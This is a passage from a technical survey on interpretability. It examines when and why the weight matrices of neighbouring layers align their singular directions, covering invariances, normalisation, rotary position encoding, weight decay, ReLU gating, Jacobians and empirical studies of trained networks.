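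A general invertible matrix T can change the alignment between layers even when the layers compensate for it, because each output direction u becomes Tu while each input direction v becomes the inverse transpose of T times v. Suppose one neuron writes along (1, 0) and a later neuron reads along (1, 0), and let T add three times the first coordinate to the second. The first neuron now writes along (1, 3), and the second still reads along (1, 0). The signal between them is still 1, but their alignment has fallen from 1 to 0.32. For a single pair, a suitable T can turn any nonzero alignment into any other nonzero value up to 1, but an alignment of exactly zero stays zero.

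Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) argue in *Flag Varieties* that the dimension of the intersection between the layers' subspaces stays the same under every invertible change. They prove this for a matrix that acts on both subspaces in the same way, but a function-preserving change of weights acts on the input directions through the inverse transpose. In the two-neuron example, the subspaces are lines that coincide before the change and meet only at the origin afterwards, so the dimension of their intersection drops from one to zero. The rank of the product RW, which determines whether any direct connection exists, does stay the same.

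Real transformers mostly avoid this problem because they normalise the stream. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that with normalisation, rotations still cancel out but general invertible changes do not. *KroQuant* (2026) tested this by rotating a vector before normalisation and rotating it back afterwards. The largest error was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm and 0.92 for layer normalisation. The rotation does not cancel out under layer normalisation because that operation subtracts the mean and scales each coordinate separately. Theus and colleagues show how to fold both steps into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only RMSNorm.

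The model computes the length of the stream vector at every layer, so lengths and angles in the stream are part of the computation. This is a good answer to the objection that cosines there depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. It doesn't apply to the hidden units of a feed-forward block or to the queries and keys in a standard head, because the model doesn't compute their lengths. It also doesn't show that the model uses all directions in the stream equally, which a plain cosine assumes.

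### Normalisation gains

RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. An analyst can leave the gains where they are or multiply them into the matrices that read the stream next, and this choice changes the alignment. Suppose a component writes along (0.6, 0.8), the raw weights of a later component point in the same direction, and the gains are 2 and 0.5. With the gains folded in, the later component reads along (1.2, 0.4), and the alignment drops from 1 to 0.82.

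The folded version is better. If we halved the gain on one coordinate and doubled the matching weights in every matrix that reads through that normalisation layer, the raw alignments would change, but the model's function and the folded matrices would not.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that when the gains stay separate and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only permitted rotations and reflections are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Sweeney found no two coordinates with the same gains in any of five public models. Permitted changes altered the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, whereas independent sign flips in GPT-2, which its layer normalisation does not permit, altered its outputs by 106. The permitted changes leave every cosine unchanged, so they don't affect alignment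 whether or not the analyst folds the gains.

### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). In a head with 64 dimensions, RoPE splits each query and key into 32 pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens, through the matrix

W_QK(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K

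where R(Δ) contains the rotations. Most choices of S no longer cancel, because R(Δ) stands between the two factors. Tran and colleagues prove that the remaining query-key symmetries consist of one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of entries, which gives 64 free numbers per head instead of 4,096. The rescalings can still change the singular directions of the separate W_Q and W_K matrices. The freedom between W_V and W_O is as large as before.

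At any fixed distance, W_QK(Δ) is the same for all equivalent weights, and so is its alignment with an earlier head. But the matrix changes with distance, and decomposing W_QᵀW_K alone measures alignment only at distance zero. For example, if W_Q is the identity and W_K is diag(2, 1) on a single pair of entries, the strongest query-side direction of W_QK(Δ) is (1, 0) turned by the rotation angle. In standard RoPE, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. For that pair, a component that writes along (1, 0) has an alignment of 1 with this head at distance zero and about 0.004 at a distance of 11 tokens.

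How much this matters varies from head to head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures it with ρ, the squared size of the difference between W_QK(Δ) and W_QK(0) divided by the squared size of W_QK(0), averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads all had low ρ, falling within the lowest 7% of heads in one model, the lowest 30% in another, and between those figures in the other two. W_QK(0) is a fair summary of heads with low ρ, which match tokens mainly by content, but a poor one of heads whose attention depends heavily on position.

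### Nearly equal strengths

Even when the function determines a matrix exactly, the matrix's singular directions may not be unique or stable. If two singular values are equal, their singular directions are not unique, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate those directions by a large angle.

The strongest direction of diag(1.01, 1.00) is (1, 0). Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries changes the output for any input by at most 1% of the input's length, but it rotates the strongest direction by about 32°. If a later layer reads along (1, 0), its alignment with the strongest direction falls from 1 to 0.85, although the network computes almost the same function. Rounding the weights or training for slightly longer could easily cause a change of this size.

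Wedin's theorem, a standard result in matrix analysis, limits how far a direction can turn. If E is the change in the matrix and ‖E‖₂ is its largest singular value, the angle θ between the old and new top directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖₂ / (σ₁ − σ₂)

In the example, ‖E‖₂ and the gap between the strengths are both 0.01, so the bound is 2, which doesn't limit how far the direction can turn. If the original matrix were diag(2, 1), the gap would be 1 and the same change could turn the direction by at most about 1.1°.

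One remedy is to group directions whose strengths are close and compare the subspaces they span. The relevant gap is then between the group's strengths and the remaining ones. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, takes this approach and leaves a buffer around each boundary, so that rotations within a nearly tied group do not count as misalignment. In the two-dimensional example, the group would contain both directions and span the whole plane, so its span would not move.

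### What weight decay selects

Defenders of alignment can reply that training is not equally likely to produce each of these equivalent sets of weights. For linear layers, weight decay provably favours the aligned and balanced version.

Let P = W₂W₁ be the product of two linear layers, with strengths Sᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ. Each strength satisfies

Sᵢ = uᵢᵀW₂W₁vᵢ = (W₂ᵀuᵢ)·(W₁vᵢ) ≤ ½‖W₂ᵀuᵢ‖² + ½‖W₁vᵢ‖²

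because twice the dot product of two vectors is never more than the sum of their squared lengths. Now add this up over all i. The uᵢ are unit vectors at right angles, so the terms ‖W₂ᵀuᵢ‖² add up to at most ‖W₂‖², and in the same way the terms ‖W₁vᵢ‖² add up to at most ‖W₁‖². Therefore

S₁ + S₂ + … ≤ ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

The sum on the left is the nuclear norm of P. It depends only on the product, so no factorisation of P can have a penalty below it. Equality requires W₂ᵀuᵢ = W₁vᵢ for every i, with no weight left over in other directions. Then W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so the layers are balanced. We can reach the bound by giving each layer strength √Sᵢ along a shared direction. Morrow constructs balanced query and key matrices this way, and Merullo and colleagues use the same split to put an edited OV matrix back into a model.

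For the toy matrices A and B, both sides equal 125. The rescaling that lowered their alignment to 0.63 raises the right-hand side to 183.5. The bound shows that balanced layers have the highest composition score possible for their product. The only freedom left at the minimum is a rotation shared by both layers, which doesn't change any cosines.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues is consistent with this. They retrained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers from different random starts, then interpolated between the weights of two runs and measured how far the loss rose between them. Matching the order of the heads left 62–91% of the original rise. Also rotating the inside of each head to match left 10–16%, and allowing every change the architecture permits left 7–12%. Most of the removable difference between runs was therefore a rotation, as we would expect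 if both runs had ended near balance. The experiment did not test weight decay directly.

For linear layers, however, weight decay removes the arbitrariness by setting the alignment to 1 whatever the network has learned, so the alignment is uninformative.

This problem is less severe for ReLU layers. Rescaling a neuron keeps the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors fixed, so the penalty is again smallest when the two lengths are equal. Weight decay therefore selects exactly one of a ReLU network's rescalings. In the diagonal example, it favors the aligned version, whose squared weights sum to 10, over the misaligned one, whose squared weights sum to 66.25. But equal lengths do not force the directions to match. The matrix diag(√52, √73) gives each neuron the same outgoing length as its incoming length in A, but the matrix's strongest input direction has an alignment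 of only 0.8 with A's strongest output direction. In a ReLU network trained with weight decay, alignment can thus be well defined and still vary from one network to another.

Weight decay constrains pairs of components in a residual stream even less. In a transformer without normalisation and with separate embedding and output matrices, changing the stream's basis by an invertible matrix cannot affect the loss, so at a stationary point it cannot reduce the penalty either. The output Gram matrices of all the components that write to the stream must therefore have the same sum as the input Gram matrices of all the components that read from it, but the matrices of any individual pair need not match.

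### Measures that hold steady

Products and whole subspaces are more stable than single directions. Wang notes that the composition score depends only on Gram matrices, so it doesn't matter which singular directions we choose when strengths are tied. If the reading matrix is diag(1.01, 1.00), the small change that turned the writing matrix's top direction by 32° changes the composition score by less than 0.0001. Near-ties within the subspaces being compared also don't affect the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues.

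| What the researcher compares | Invertible change inside a head | Rotation of the stream | General change of the stream, without normalisation | Small change when strengths are nearly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of separate Q, K, V or O matrices | Changes | Same | Changes | Can change a lot |
| Single directions of QK or OV products | Same | Same | Changes | Can change a lot |
| Composition score of whole QK and OV products | Same | Same | Changes | Changes little |
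| Projection kernel | Same | Same | Changes | Changes little, unless the weakest strength is near zero |
| Whether the product RW is exactly zero | Same | Same | Same | Usually becomes nonzero |

Steadier measures can be less useful. Merullo and colleagues first tried the composition score on whole heads in GPT-2 small and found that pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The connections stood out only after they split the heads into single pieces. In one layer 8 head, one piece out of 64 matched a later head's QK matrix by five standard deviations more than the average piece did. That makes single directions worth examining, but the result depends on the gap in strength between that piece and its neighbours. If the gap is small, a small change in the weights could spread the same signal over several pieces, so researchers who report an aligned direction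 should report the gap too.

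## What a nonlinearity does to an aligned direction

Balancedness forces the singular directions of neighbouring layers to match only when the layers' matrices multiply directly. Most neighbouring layers have a nonlinearity between them, which can shrink a signal, block it or change its direction even when the singular directions on either side match perfectly.

Suppose layer 1 writes a signal of size s along (1, −1)/√2 and layer 2 reads along the same direction, so their alignment is 1. One neuron receives s/√2 and the other −s/√2, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The output is (s/√2, 0) when s is positive and (0, |s|/√2) when s is negative. Either way, its component along (1, −1)/√2 is s/2, so layer 2 reads only half of the signal. The output also has a component of |s|/2 along (1, 1)/√2, where layer 1 wrote nothing.

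The result also depends on the biases, the constants a layer adds to its neurons' inputs before the ReLU. With zero bias, half the signal arrives. With a bias of −10 on both neurons, nothing gets through unless |s| is above 14.1. With a bias of +10, both neurons stay on for any |s| below 14.1, and the whole signal arrives. The weight matrices and their alignment are the same in all three cases.

A mismatch is also inconclusive. If layer 2 read only along (1, 1)/√2, its alignment with layer 1 and the product of the two matrices would both be 0, but layer 2 would still receive |s|/2. A composition score of zero rules out a direct connection between two components that share a residual stream, but not between two layers with a ReLU between them.

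### How much of a direction survives

A ReLU multiplies each neuron's input by a gate, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Let u be the shared unit direction and mₗ the gate of neuron l. If layer 1 writes su, the fraction that survives along u is

p = m₁u₁² + m₂u₂² + …

Here p is the share of the sum of u's squared entries that comes from neurons that are on. The rest of the output is at right angles to u and has size |s|√(p(1 − p)). When p is ½, as in the example without biases, the parts of the output along u and at right angles to it are equal in size. p is 1 only if every neuron where u has a nonzero entry is on.

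If the layer writes only along u and there are no biases, the output is ½(su + |s||u|), where |u| is u with every entry made positive. In a wide layer, an arbitrary direction has about half of its squared length on positive entries, so about half of the signal passes through whatever the sign of s. A direction whose entries are all positive passes through completely when s is positive and not at all when s is negative.

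Real layers write along many directions at once, and the gates depend on the sum. A signal along one direction can therefore open or close the path for another. The toy matrices A and B, whose directions all match, give these outputs with and without a ReLU between them:

| Input | Output without the ReLU | Output with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (100, 0) | (100, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (−100, 0) | (0, 0) |
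| (0, 1) | (0, 25) | (24, 9) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −25) | (24, −16) |

The stronger pathway transmits positive signals perfectly but blocks negative ones. Signals on the weaker pathway come out mainly along the first axis, which belonged to the stronger pathway.

### Measuring how gates mix directions

Nyström measures this mixing with a commutator, MP − PM, where M is the diagonal matrix of gates and P = W₁W₁ᵀ is the layer's output Gram matrix. The commutator is zero when the gates move no signal between output directions of different strength. For the toy matrix A with only the first neuron on, the commutator has rows (0, 36) and (−36, 0).

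Nyström identifies four sources of mismatch between the directions that a layer writes most strongly and those to which the network's output is most sensitive. They are the gates, mismatch carried back from later layers, imbalance between neighbouring layers, and variation in sensitivity across inputs. Large mismatches from different sources can cancel, so a small total does not show that the gates leave the directions unchanged. In Nyström's regression experiments, training cut the error about a thousandfold without reducing the normalised gate commutator.

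Xiao and colleagues compare the average activity of the gates with the subspace that holds the network's final hidden features. In networks they trained on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, the commutator was 0 for a 50-layer linear network, 1.22 for a 10-layer ReLU network and 1.46 for a 50-layer ReLU network. They conclude that nonlinearities generally prevent individual directions from matching exactly, although whole subspaces can still match.

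The measurements show only that the gates treat some neurons differently from others. Inferring failed alignment from this relies on a heuristic equation. The inference also doesn't establish how close a trained ReLU network can get to an exact match, which turns out to be very close.

### Near-perfect alignment across a ReLU

Lee trained 1,024 networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each network has five weight matrices, with a ReLU after all but the last. The training set contains 5,108 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Such networks fit their training examples early, but their weights keep changing long afterwards, so researchers can watch alignment form.

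Half of the networks were trained with AdamW, each from its own random starting weights. The other 512 were trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step. The SGLD networks all started from the same weights and differed only in the noise added during training. Both methods included weight decay.

Lee compares only the strongest directions of neighbouring layers, which would have an alignment of about 0.05 by chance. Lee excludes layer 1, which takes the raw input, so three neighbouring pairs remain. Under AdamW, their alignment was between 0.38 and 0.45 at step 10,000, rose to between 0.81 and 0.97 by step 30,000, and averaged close to 1 from step 50,000 on.

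Under SGLD, alignment was only partial, and layers 2 and 3 did not align at all. The table gives averages from step 60,000 on.

| Networks and layers | Alignment of strongest directions | Squared overlap of the top five directions |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, all three pairs | About 0.96 | 0.98–1.00 |
| SGLD, layers 2 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| SGLD, layers 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| SGLD, layers 4 and 5 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
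| Chance | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Comparing the top five directions guards against near-ties, since the strongest direction in most of these layers is only 3–4% stronger than the next. Even the top five directions of layers 2 and 3 overlap no more than chance would predict, so near-ties in the ranking don't explain those layers' failure.

### The mismatch equation

Lee explains the pattern by extending the conservation law for linear layers. That law holds because W₂ᵀ(∂L/∂W₂) and (∂L/∂W₁)W₁ᵀ are equal. A ReLU makes them differ. Let zₗ be the input to neuron l, including its bias, and let eₖ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of neuron k. On one training example, entry (k, l) of W₂ᵀ(∂L/∂W₂) is eₖmₗzₗ, because layer 2 receives zₗ only if neuron l is on. The same entry of (∂L/∂W₁)W₁ᵀ is eₖmₖzₗ, because the gradient passes back through neuron k only if neuron k is on. Averaged over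 the training examples, the difference is

Kₖₗ = average of eₖzₗ(mₗ − mₖ)

This is zero whenever the two neurons switch on and off together. It is also zero when k and l are the same neuron, which gives Du and colleagues' weaker rule that one number per neuron is conserved. Without a ReLU, every gate is 1, so K is zero and the linear law holds again.

The mismatch D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, with layer 1's biases included as an extra column of W₁, then changes at each SGLD step according to

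new D = (1 − ηλ)²D − η(1 − ηλ)(K + Kᵀ) + η²Q + R

where η is the step size and λ the weight decay. The Q term is small when the steps are small. The noise term, R, on average adds the same amount to every squared strength, so it does not turn the directions. That leaves two opposing effects. Weight decay shrinks the mismatch at every step, and neurons that switch separately keep restoring it. If training without noise comes to rest, the mismatch is exactly −K/λ.

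Two layers should therefore align along a direction if the neurons it uses are always on, and may fail to align if many of them are off on some examples. Lee tests this with an off-ratio, which is the fraction of the squared signal along a layer's strongest output direction, summed over the training examples, that falls on switched-off neurons. Under SGLD, the off-ratio was 0.57 for layer 2, which does not align with layer 3, compared with 0.05 for layer 3 and 0.18 for layer 4. For the top five directions in the AdamW networks, it averaged below 0.005.

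The off-ratio separates the pair that fails to align from the pairs that do, but it only weakly predicts how strongly a pair aligns in a particular network. For layers 3 and 4, its correlation with alignment across networks was only −0.28. The test covers three pairs of layers, and because all the SGLD networks share their starting weights, the failure of layers 2 and 3 to align does not count as 512 independent confirmations of the rule.

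The equation is also exact only for SGLD. It holds approximately for AdamW from about step 30,000, when the optimiser's rescaling has become nearly equal for most weights. Most of the alignment under AdamW had already formed by then, so Lee's derivation is a plausible but unproven explanation of the alignment in those networks.

### Noise can hide a match

The partial alignment under SGLD may understate how well the learned parts of the layers match. Lee models each layer as a learned matrix plus random noise. If the learned direction is ρ times as strong as the noise scale, with ρ above 1, the measured alignment of two perfectly matched wide layers approaches

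1 − 1/ρ²

At ρ = 1.3, the alignment is 0.41, about what Lee measured for layers 3 and 4. When ρ is 1 or less, the learned direction cannot be distinguished from the noise, and the measured alignment falls to chance.

The timing fits this account. At step 20,000, only 0.2% of the SGLD networks had a direction stronger than the noise in every layer from 2 to 5. By step 40,000, 92% did, and alignment had appeared in the later pairs. Low alignment in noisy weights is therefore weak evidence that two layers do not match. Noise cannot explain the result for layers 2 and 3, however, because their alignment remained at chance after their learned directions had also risen above the noise.

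### What Lee's pushes measure

Lee also tested how the layers affect one another during training. At many stages, Lee copied a network and, over 32 training steps, pushed one layer of the copy to change how that layer's strength was spread across its pieces. Lee then trained the copy and the original side by side and measured how much this spread changed in the other layers. The mutual response of two layers is the average of each layer's effect on the other.

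Early in training, the response was weak and had no stable order. Late in training, neighbouring layers responded most to each other, layers two apart responded less, and layers three apart responded least. About 500 steps after a push, this order held in 99.6% of the AdamW networks, up from 30.3% early in training. The SGLD figure was 92.1%, up from 26.1%, but it covers only 165 networks. SGLD training repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and Lee discarded the affected comparisons.

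These responses show how layers affect each other's learning, but they don't show whether the signal along an aligned direction helps produce the answer. When the network computes an answer, layer 2 can affect layer 5 only through layers 3 and 4. During training, however, every layer's gradient depends on the same output error, so a change to layer 2 immediately alters the next update of layer 5. Lee separated the part of the response caused by the changed error from the part caused by a direct change in how the other layer's weights affect the output. The direct part was only about 2% as large as the error part under AdamW, and 5–16% as large under SGLD.

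Alignment can still explain the response. If two layers share a direction and every neuron involved is active, the signal leaving the second layer is proportional to the product of the two strengths. Raising either strength by 1% therefore raises that signal by 1% on every input, so both changes affect the outputs in the same way and training responds to them alike. Late in the AdamW networks, the output changes caused by pushing neighbouring layers had an average cosine of 0.91. Lee calculated a cosine of at most 0.03 for pushes along a random direction or each layer's tenth-strongest direction.

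Across the AdamW networks, the correlation between alignment and mutual response was 0.80 at step 20,000, fell to 0.14 at step 40,000, and then stayed between −0.16 and −0.08. By then nearly every network had an alignment close to 1, so alignment could no longer explain why some networks responded more than others. Under SGLD, where alignment still varied, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.62.

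### Alignment without generalisation

Fourteen of the AdamW networks fitted every training example but never learned to add. Their accuracy on new questions never rose above 3%, while the other 498 networks averaged 97% at the end of training. All 14 still developed the same order by distance about 500 steps after a push, and their average alignment was 0.98, compared with 0.96 in the networks that generalised.

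As with linear networks fitted to shuffled labels, a researcher who saw only the alignments could not tell which networks had learned addition.

### One linear map for each input

Some researchers take account of the gates by decomposing the Jacobian instead of the separate weight matrices. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and so describes the network's local linear map around one input. For a ReLU network without biases, it is

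J(x) = W_L M_{L−1}(x) … W₂M₁(x)W₁

where each M(x) is the diagonal matrix of gates for input x. As long as the gates stay the same, this map is exact, and the network's output is J(x)x.

In the toy network, both neurons are on for the input (1, 0), and the Jacobian is diag(100, 25). For (0, −1), only the first neuron is on, and the Jacobian has a single piece of strength 52, which reads and writes along (0.83, −0.55). For (0, 1), only the second neuron is on, and the single piece has strength 73 and lies along (0.94, 0.35). The Jacobian is correct for each input, but its singular directions change between inputs. Calculating it also requires running the network, so it cannot provide a map of circuits from the weights alone.

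Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (*Make Haste Slowly*, 2025) treated each pattern of gates as a separate linear pathway trained on the examples that activate it. They applied this to a task that a network can solve with either two pathways or four, depending on whether it uses a linear shortcut. In simulations, the ReLU network behaved like whichever arrangement learned faster. To make the learning equations solvable, they assumed that the weights align with the singular directions of the data each pathway receives. The theory's success is therefore not independent evidence that such alignment marks a pathway.

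In the second task, the network must give the properties of an object in one of several contexts, and the ReLU network behaves like four overlapping pathways. Each context-specific pathway is active in two contexts but also produces outputs that belong to a third, and other pathways learn to cancel these errors. Even a genuine pathway may therefore be hard to interpret on its own, and removing it would also expose errors it had been cancelling in other pathways.

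### Products that align on their own

Jacobians have a source of false matches that single layers lack. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) prove that the output directions of a product FG approach those of F when the singular values of F are far enough apart. The result does not require balancedness or training.

For example, let G have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If F is diag(2, 1), the strongest output direction of FG is about 15° away from F's. If F is diag(100, 1), the angle is only 0.3°. The second F stretches one direction so much that almost any signal it receives comes out along that direction.

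Depth alone can produce the necessary gap. Haas and colleagues prove that in a product of random layers with random gates, the ratio of each strength to the next larger one tends to zero as layers are added. With every gate open, they also compared the output directions of a whole product of random layers with those of its later half. Their measure approaches 1 when the large entries in the table of cosines are near the diagonal. The measure was 0.26 for 2 layers, 0.49 for 10 and 0.84 for 20. Training a 10-layer version on images of handwritten digits strengthened the effect.

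These experiments held the gates fixed instead of letting the input set them, and the alignment theorem concerns the limit of extreme separation. Haas and colleagues also assume without proof that the separation and alignment persist through training. They study a different kind of alignment too, comparing the output directions of two products that share their final layers, not the output directions of one layer with the input directions of the next. Still, the result is relevant to reports that Jacobians from different depths share their singular directions in residual networks and language models. A deep network with random weights can show the same agreement, so it should serve as the baseline.

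### Frozen and averaged maps of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, builds an exact linear map for each input to a language model by freezing the model's nonlinear parts (the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer, and the gates in the feed-forward blocks) at the values they take on that input. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the frozen map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. A few singular directions dominated the map, and many of the strongest corresponded to words related to the prediction.

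The accuracy is less informative than it looks, because infinitely many matrices map a given input to a given output. The frozen map also may not predict the effect of a small change in the input. For example, Golden freezes the gate in the Swish activation function, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a smooth gate between 0 and 1. At x = −2 the gate is 0.119, so the frozen map has a slope of 0.119 and gives the correct output, −0.238. But the gate changes with x, and the true slope is −0.091. If x rises slightly, the output falls, while the frozen map predicts that it will rise. Golden notes that the map is valid only at the input it was computed for.

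An ordinary Jacobian gives the effect of small changes, but again only near one input. Some researchers average the Jacobian over many texts to get a single matrix for the whole model. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) decomposes such an average for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and uses the strengths to separate "live" directions, to which the final layer is sensitive, from "quiet" ones. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the average covers many prompts and token positions, while a Jacobian's usual meaning holds only near the input where it is computed.

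In the opening ReLU example, averaging the gates hides a change of direction. The gates are diag(1, 0) for positive s and diag(0, 1) for negative s. If both signs are equally common, the average is diag(½, ½), which halves every signal without changing its direction. Yet the ReLU sends |s|/2 along (1, 1)/√2 for every nonzero s. This component is always positive, but its derivative is ½ for positive s and −½ for negative s, so the derivatives cancel in the average Jacobian.

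### Attention and normalisation

In a transformer, the effect of an alignment between two heads depends on how the later head uses the earlier head's signal. If the signal changes what the later head copies (V-composition), its path is linear once the attention weights are fixed. But the later head multiplies the signal by its attention to the position where the signal was written. If that attention is 0.01, only 1% of the signal gets through, even with an alignment of 1.

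If the signal changes where the later head attends (Q- or K-composition), it has to pass through the softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and an aligned signal adds 1 to the score of one of them. If the scores were equal, that position's attention weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If its score was 6 lower than the other's, the weight rises only from 0.002 to 0.007. If the signal adds 1 to both scores, the weights don't change. So an earlier head that writes the same vector at every position would have no effect on the later head's attention through its keys, however well the directions match.

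The query and key matrices multiply before the softmax. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examined a transformer in which this pair showed a visible band of alignment among otherwise weak matches.

Normalisation makes the strength of a signal depend on everything else in the residual stream. A component that writes a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6 of the normalised length if the rest of the stream is at right angles to it and has length 4. If the rest has length 40, it contributes only 0.07. The cosines are the same in both cases. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) argues that in GPT-2 the normalisation divisor, which analysts usually treat as a nuisance, can act like an if-then condition on a token's position.

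*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) removed normalisation from every size of GPT-2 by fine-tuning the models without it. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. Researchers could then calculate each component's direct effect on the output exactly. The change did not significantly improve attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. This suggests much of that method's error comes from the remaining nonlinearities, the softmax and the activation functions.

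## How much alignment trained networks show

Theory doesn't settle how much alignment to expect in a working network, so several researchers have measured it in networks trained for ordinary tasks.

### Neighbouring layers in larger networks

David Yunis tracked alignment during training in four networks for the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which includes a 2024 paper written with colleagues. The networks were a convolutional image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a recurrent speech recogniser (an LSTM) and a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Yunis averaged each result over three training runs.

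For every pair of consecutive matrices, Yunis compared the top 100 singular directions rank by rank and averaged the first ten cosines for a single score. The baseline, the same network before training, showed no alignment, so these networks do not have the balanced start that many theorems assume. A weak match appeared in the top ranks shortly after training began, then became more diffuse. Only the transformer showed a regular pattern over depth, with bands between the query and key matrices. Balancedness predicts a match between those matrices whatever the head does.

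Some of Yunis's choices probably raised the alignment figures. Yunis used only the centre position of each convolutional filter, because the edges aligned less well, and only the submatrix with the highest alignment in the LSTM. Other choices could have hidden matches. Comparing directions rank by rank misses cases where one layer's third direction matches another layer's fourth, although Yunis saw little signal away from the diagonal. Yunis also ignored residual connections, so each comparison in the transformer covered only one of the many components that write to the residual stream.

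Yunis found a similar result in Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters showed little alignment beyond the strongest direction. In the largest model, that direction aligned much later in training.

These values are far below the near-perfect alignment in Lee's small networks. Training settings may account for part of the gap. When Yunis raised the weight decay, the highest alignments increased, most of all in the transformer, where even matrices on either side of a nonlinearity began to match. Smaller starting weights also raised alignment slightly in a fully connected network. Linear theory predicts both effects. Because weight decay can change the amount of alignment on the same task, that amount is a poor guide to how many pathways a network has. At best, these measurements show possible connections, and they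 show even those only partly where a nonlinearity separates the matrices.

### True labels and random labels

In linear theory, the mismatch between layers is the same after training on correct labels as on random ones. Yunis made the same comparison in a nonlinear, four-layer, fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

The versions trained on correct and random labels both reached zero training error. The middle layers aligned in both, and stayed aligned with correct labels, but with random labels they lost that alignment as training continued. VGG-16 and the LSTM showed the same pattern more weakly, though the LSTM never fit all its random labels.

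So alignment in these networks depended on what they were learning. One possible reason comes from Lee's mismatch equation. Neurons that switch on for different examples push neighbouring layers out of alignment, and a network that must give unrelated labels to similar images may need more of these neurons. Without weight decay, nothing shrinks the resulting mismatch. Nobody has tested this explanation on Yunis's networks.

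Part of the loss of alignment may also come from how Yunis measured it. The networks trained on random labels had a higher effective rank, which means their singular values were more even. When singular values are nearly equal, individual singular directions are unstable, so a rank-by-rank comparison can show a loss of alignment even if the two layers still use the same subspace. Comparing whole groups of top directions, as Lee did, would distinguish a real loss of alignment from this measurement effect.

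Alignment that survives long training without weight decay is thus some evidence that a network has learned regularities in its data, but it does not identify any particular pair of directions as a pathway. The same inference may not hold for networks trained with weight decay, since Lee's 14 networks that memorised their examples without learning addition were as well aligned as the rest.

Yunis's one-layer transformers, trained on modular addition, fit this reading. Top-rank alignment was more common in the runs that generalised. A network trained on 30% of the possible sums without weight decay neither generalised nor showed alignment. Networks did both when trained on the same data with strong weight decay, or on 90% of the sums without weight decay. Because these runs also differed in their data or weight decay, we can't conclude from them that generalisation caused alignment or the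 reverse.

### Blocks of residual networks

A residual network adds the output of each block to a running vector, much as a transformer adds to its residual stream. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) compared the Jacobians of image classifiers' blocks on training images, excluding the skip connection's contribution to each Jacobian.

Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of block i, and let the columns of Uⱼ and Vⱼ be the top 30 output and input directions of block j. Li and Papyan computed

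UⱼᵀJᵢVⱼ

If the blocks share their directions, this table has large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Almost every pair of blocks in a network trained on 100 classes of images showed this pattern. Swapping Uⱼ and Vⱼ preserved it, so each block's input directions also matched its output directions. A block therefore writes along the directions that later blocks read, which is what alignment means for weight matrices.

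Two good baselines showed no alignment between blocks: the same networks before training, and trained networks without skip connections. The number of aligned directions also grew as the number of classes increased from 4 to 100, a link to the task that is hard to attribute to chance.

They explain the alignment with a simplified model in which training can choose each block's Jacobian freely, subject to a penalty on its size. For two blocks, an input x and a final classifier w, the network's score is

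wᵀ(I + J₂)(I + J₁)x = wᵀx + wᵀJ₁x + wᵀJ₂x + wᵀJ₂J₁x

For Jacobians of a given size, the middle two terms are largest when both blocks read along x and write along w. The last term is largest when J₂ also reads what J₁ writes. If w and x lie along the same line, one shared direction maximises all the terms. Li and Papyan prove that for two classes and any number of blocks, some optimal solution has rank-one blocks that all share the same directions. Changing the label only flips a sign, so the argument also holds for a wrong label. None of their experiments used random labels.

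Li and Papyan used heavy weight decay in the real networks too. They set it to 0.1 for convolutional networks, compared with 0.0001 for Yunis's VGG-16, and report that large values strengthen the alignment.

They also recorded the running vector. For each image, it moved through the network in a nearly straight line and in roughly equal steps. Aligned blocks produce such steps if the strength of block i is 1/i. A component that starts at 1 is then multiplied by 2, 3/2 and 4/3, so it grows to 2, 3 and 4. Real signals therefore travel along the shared directions, so the network uses these connections and they are not merely possible. But nearly all the blocks push in the same directions, so the alignment does not single out a small group of blocks as a circuit.

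### Blocks of language models

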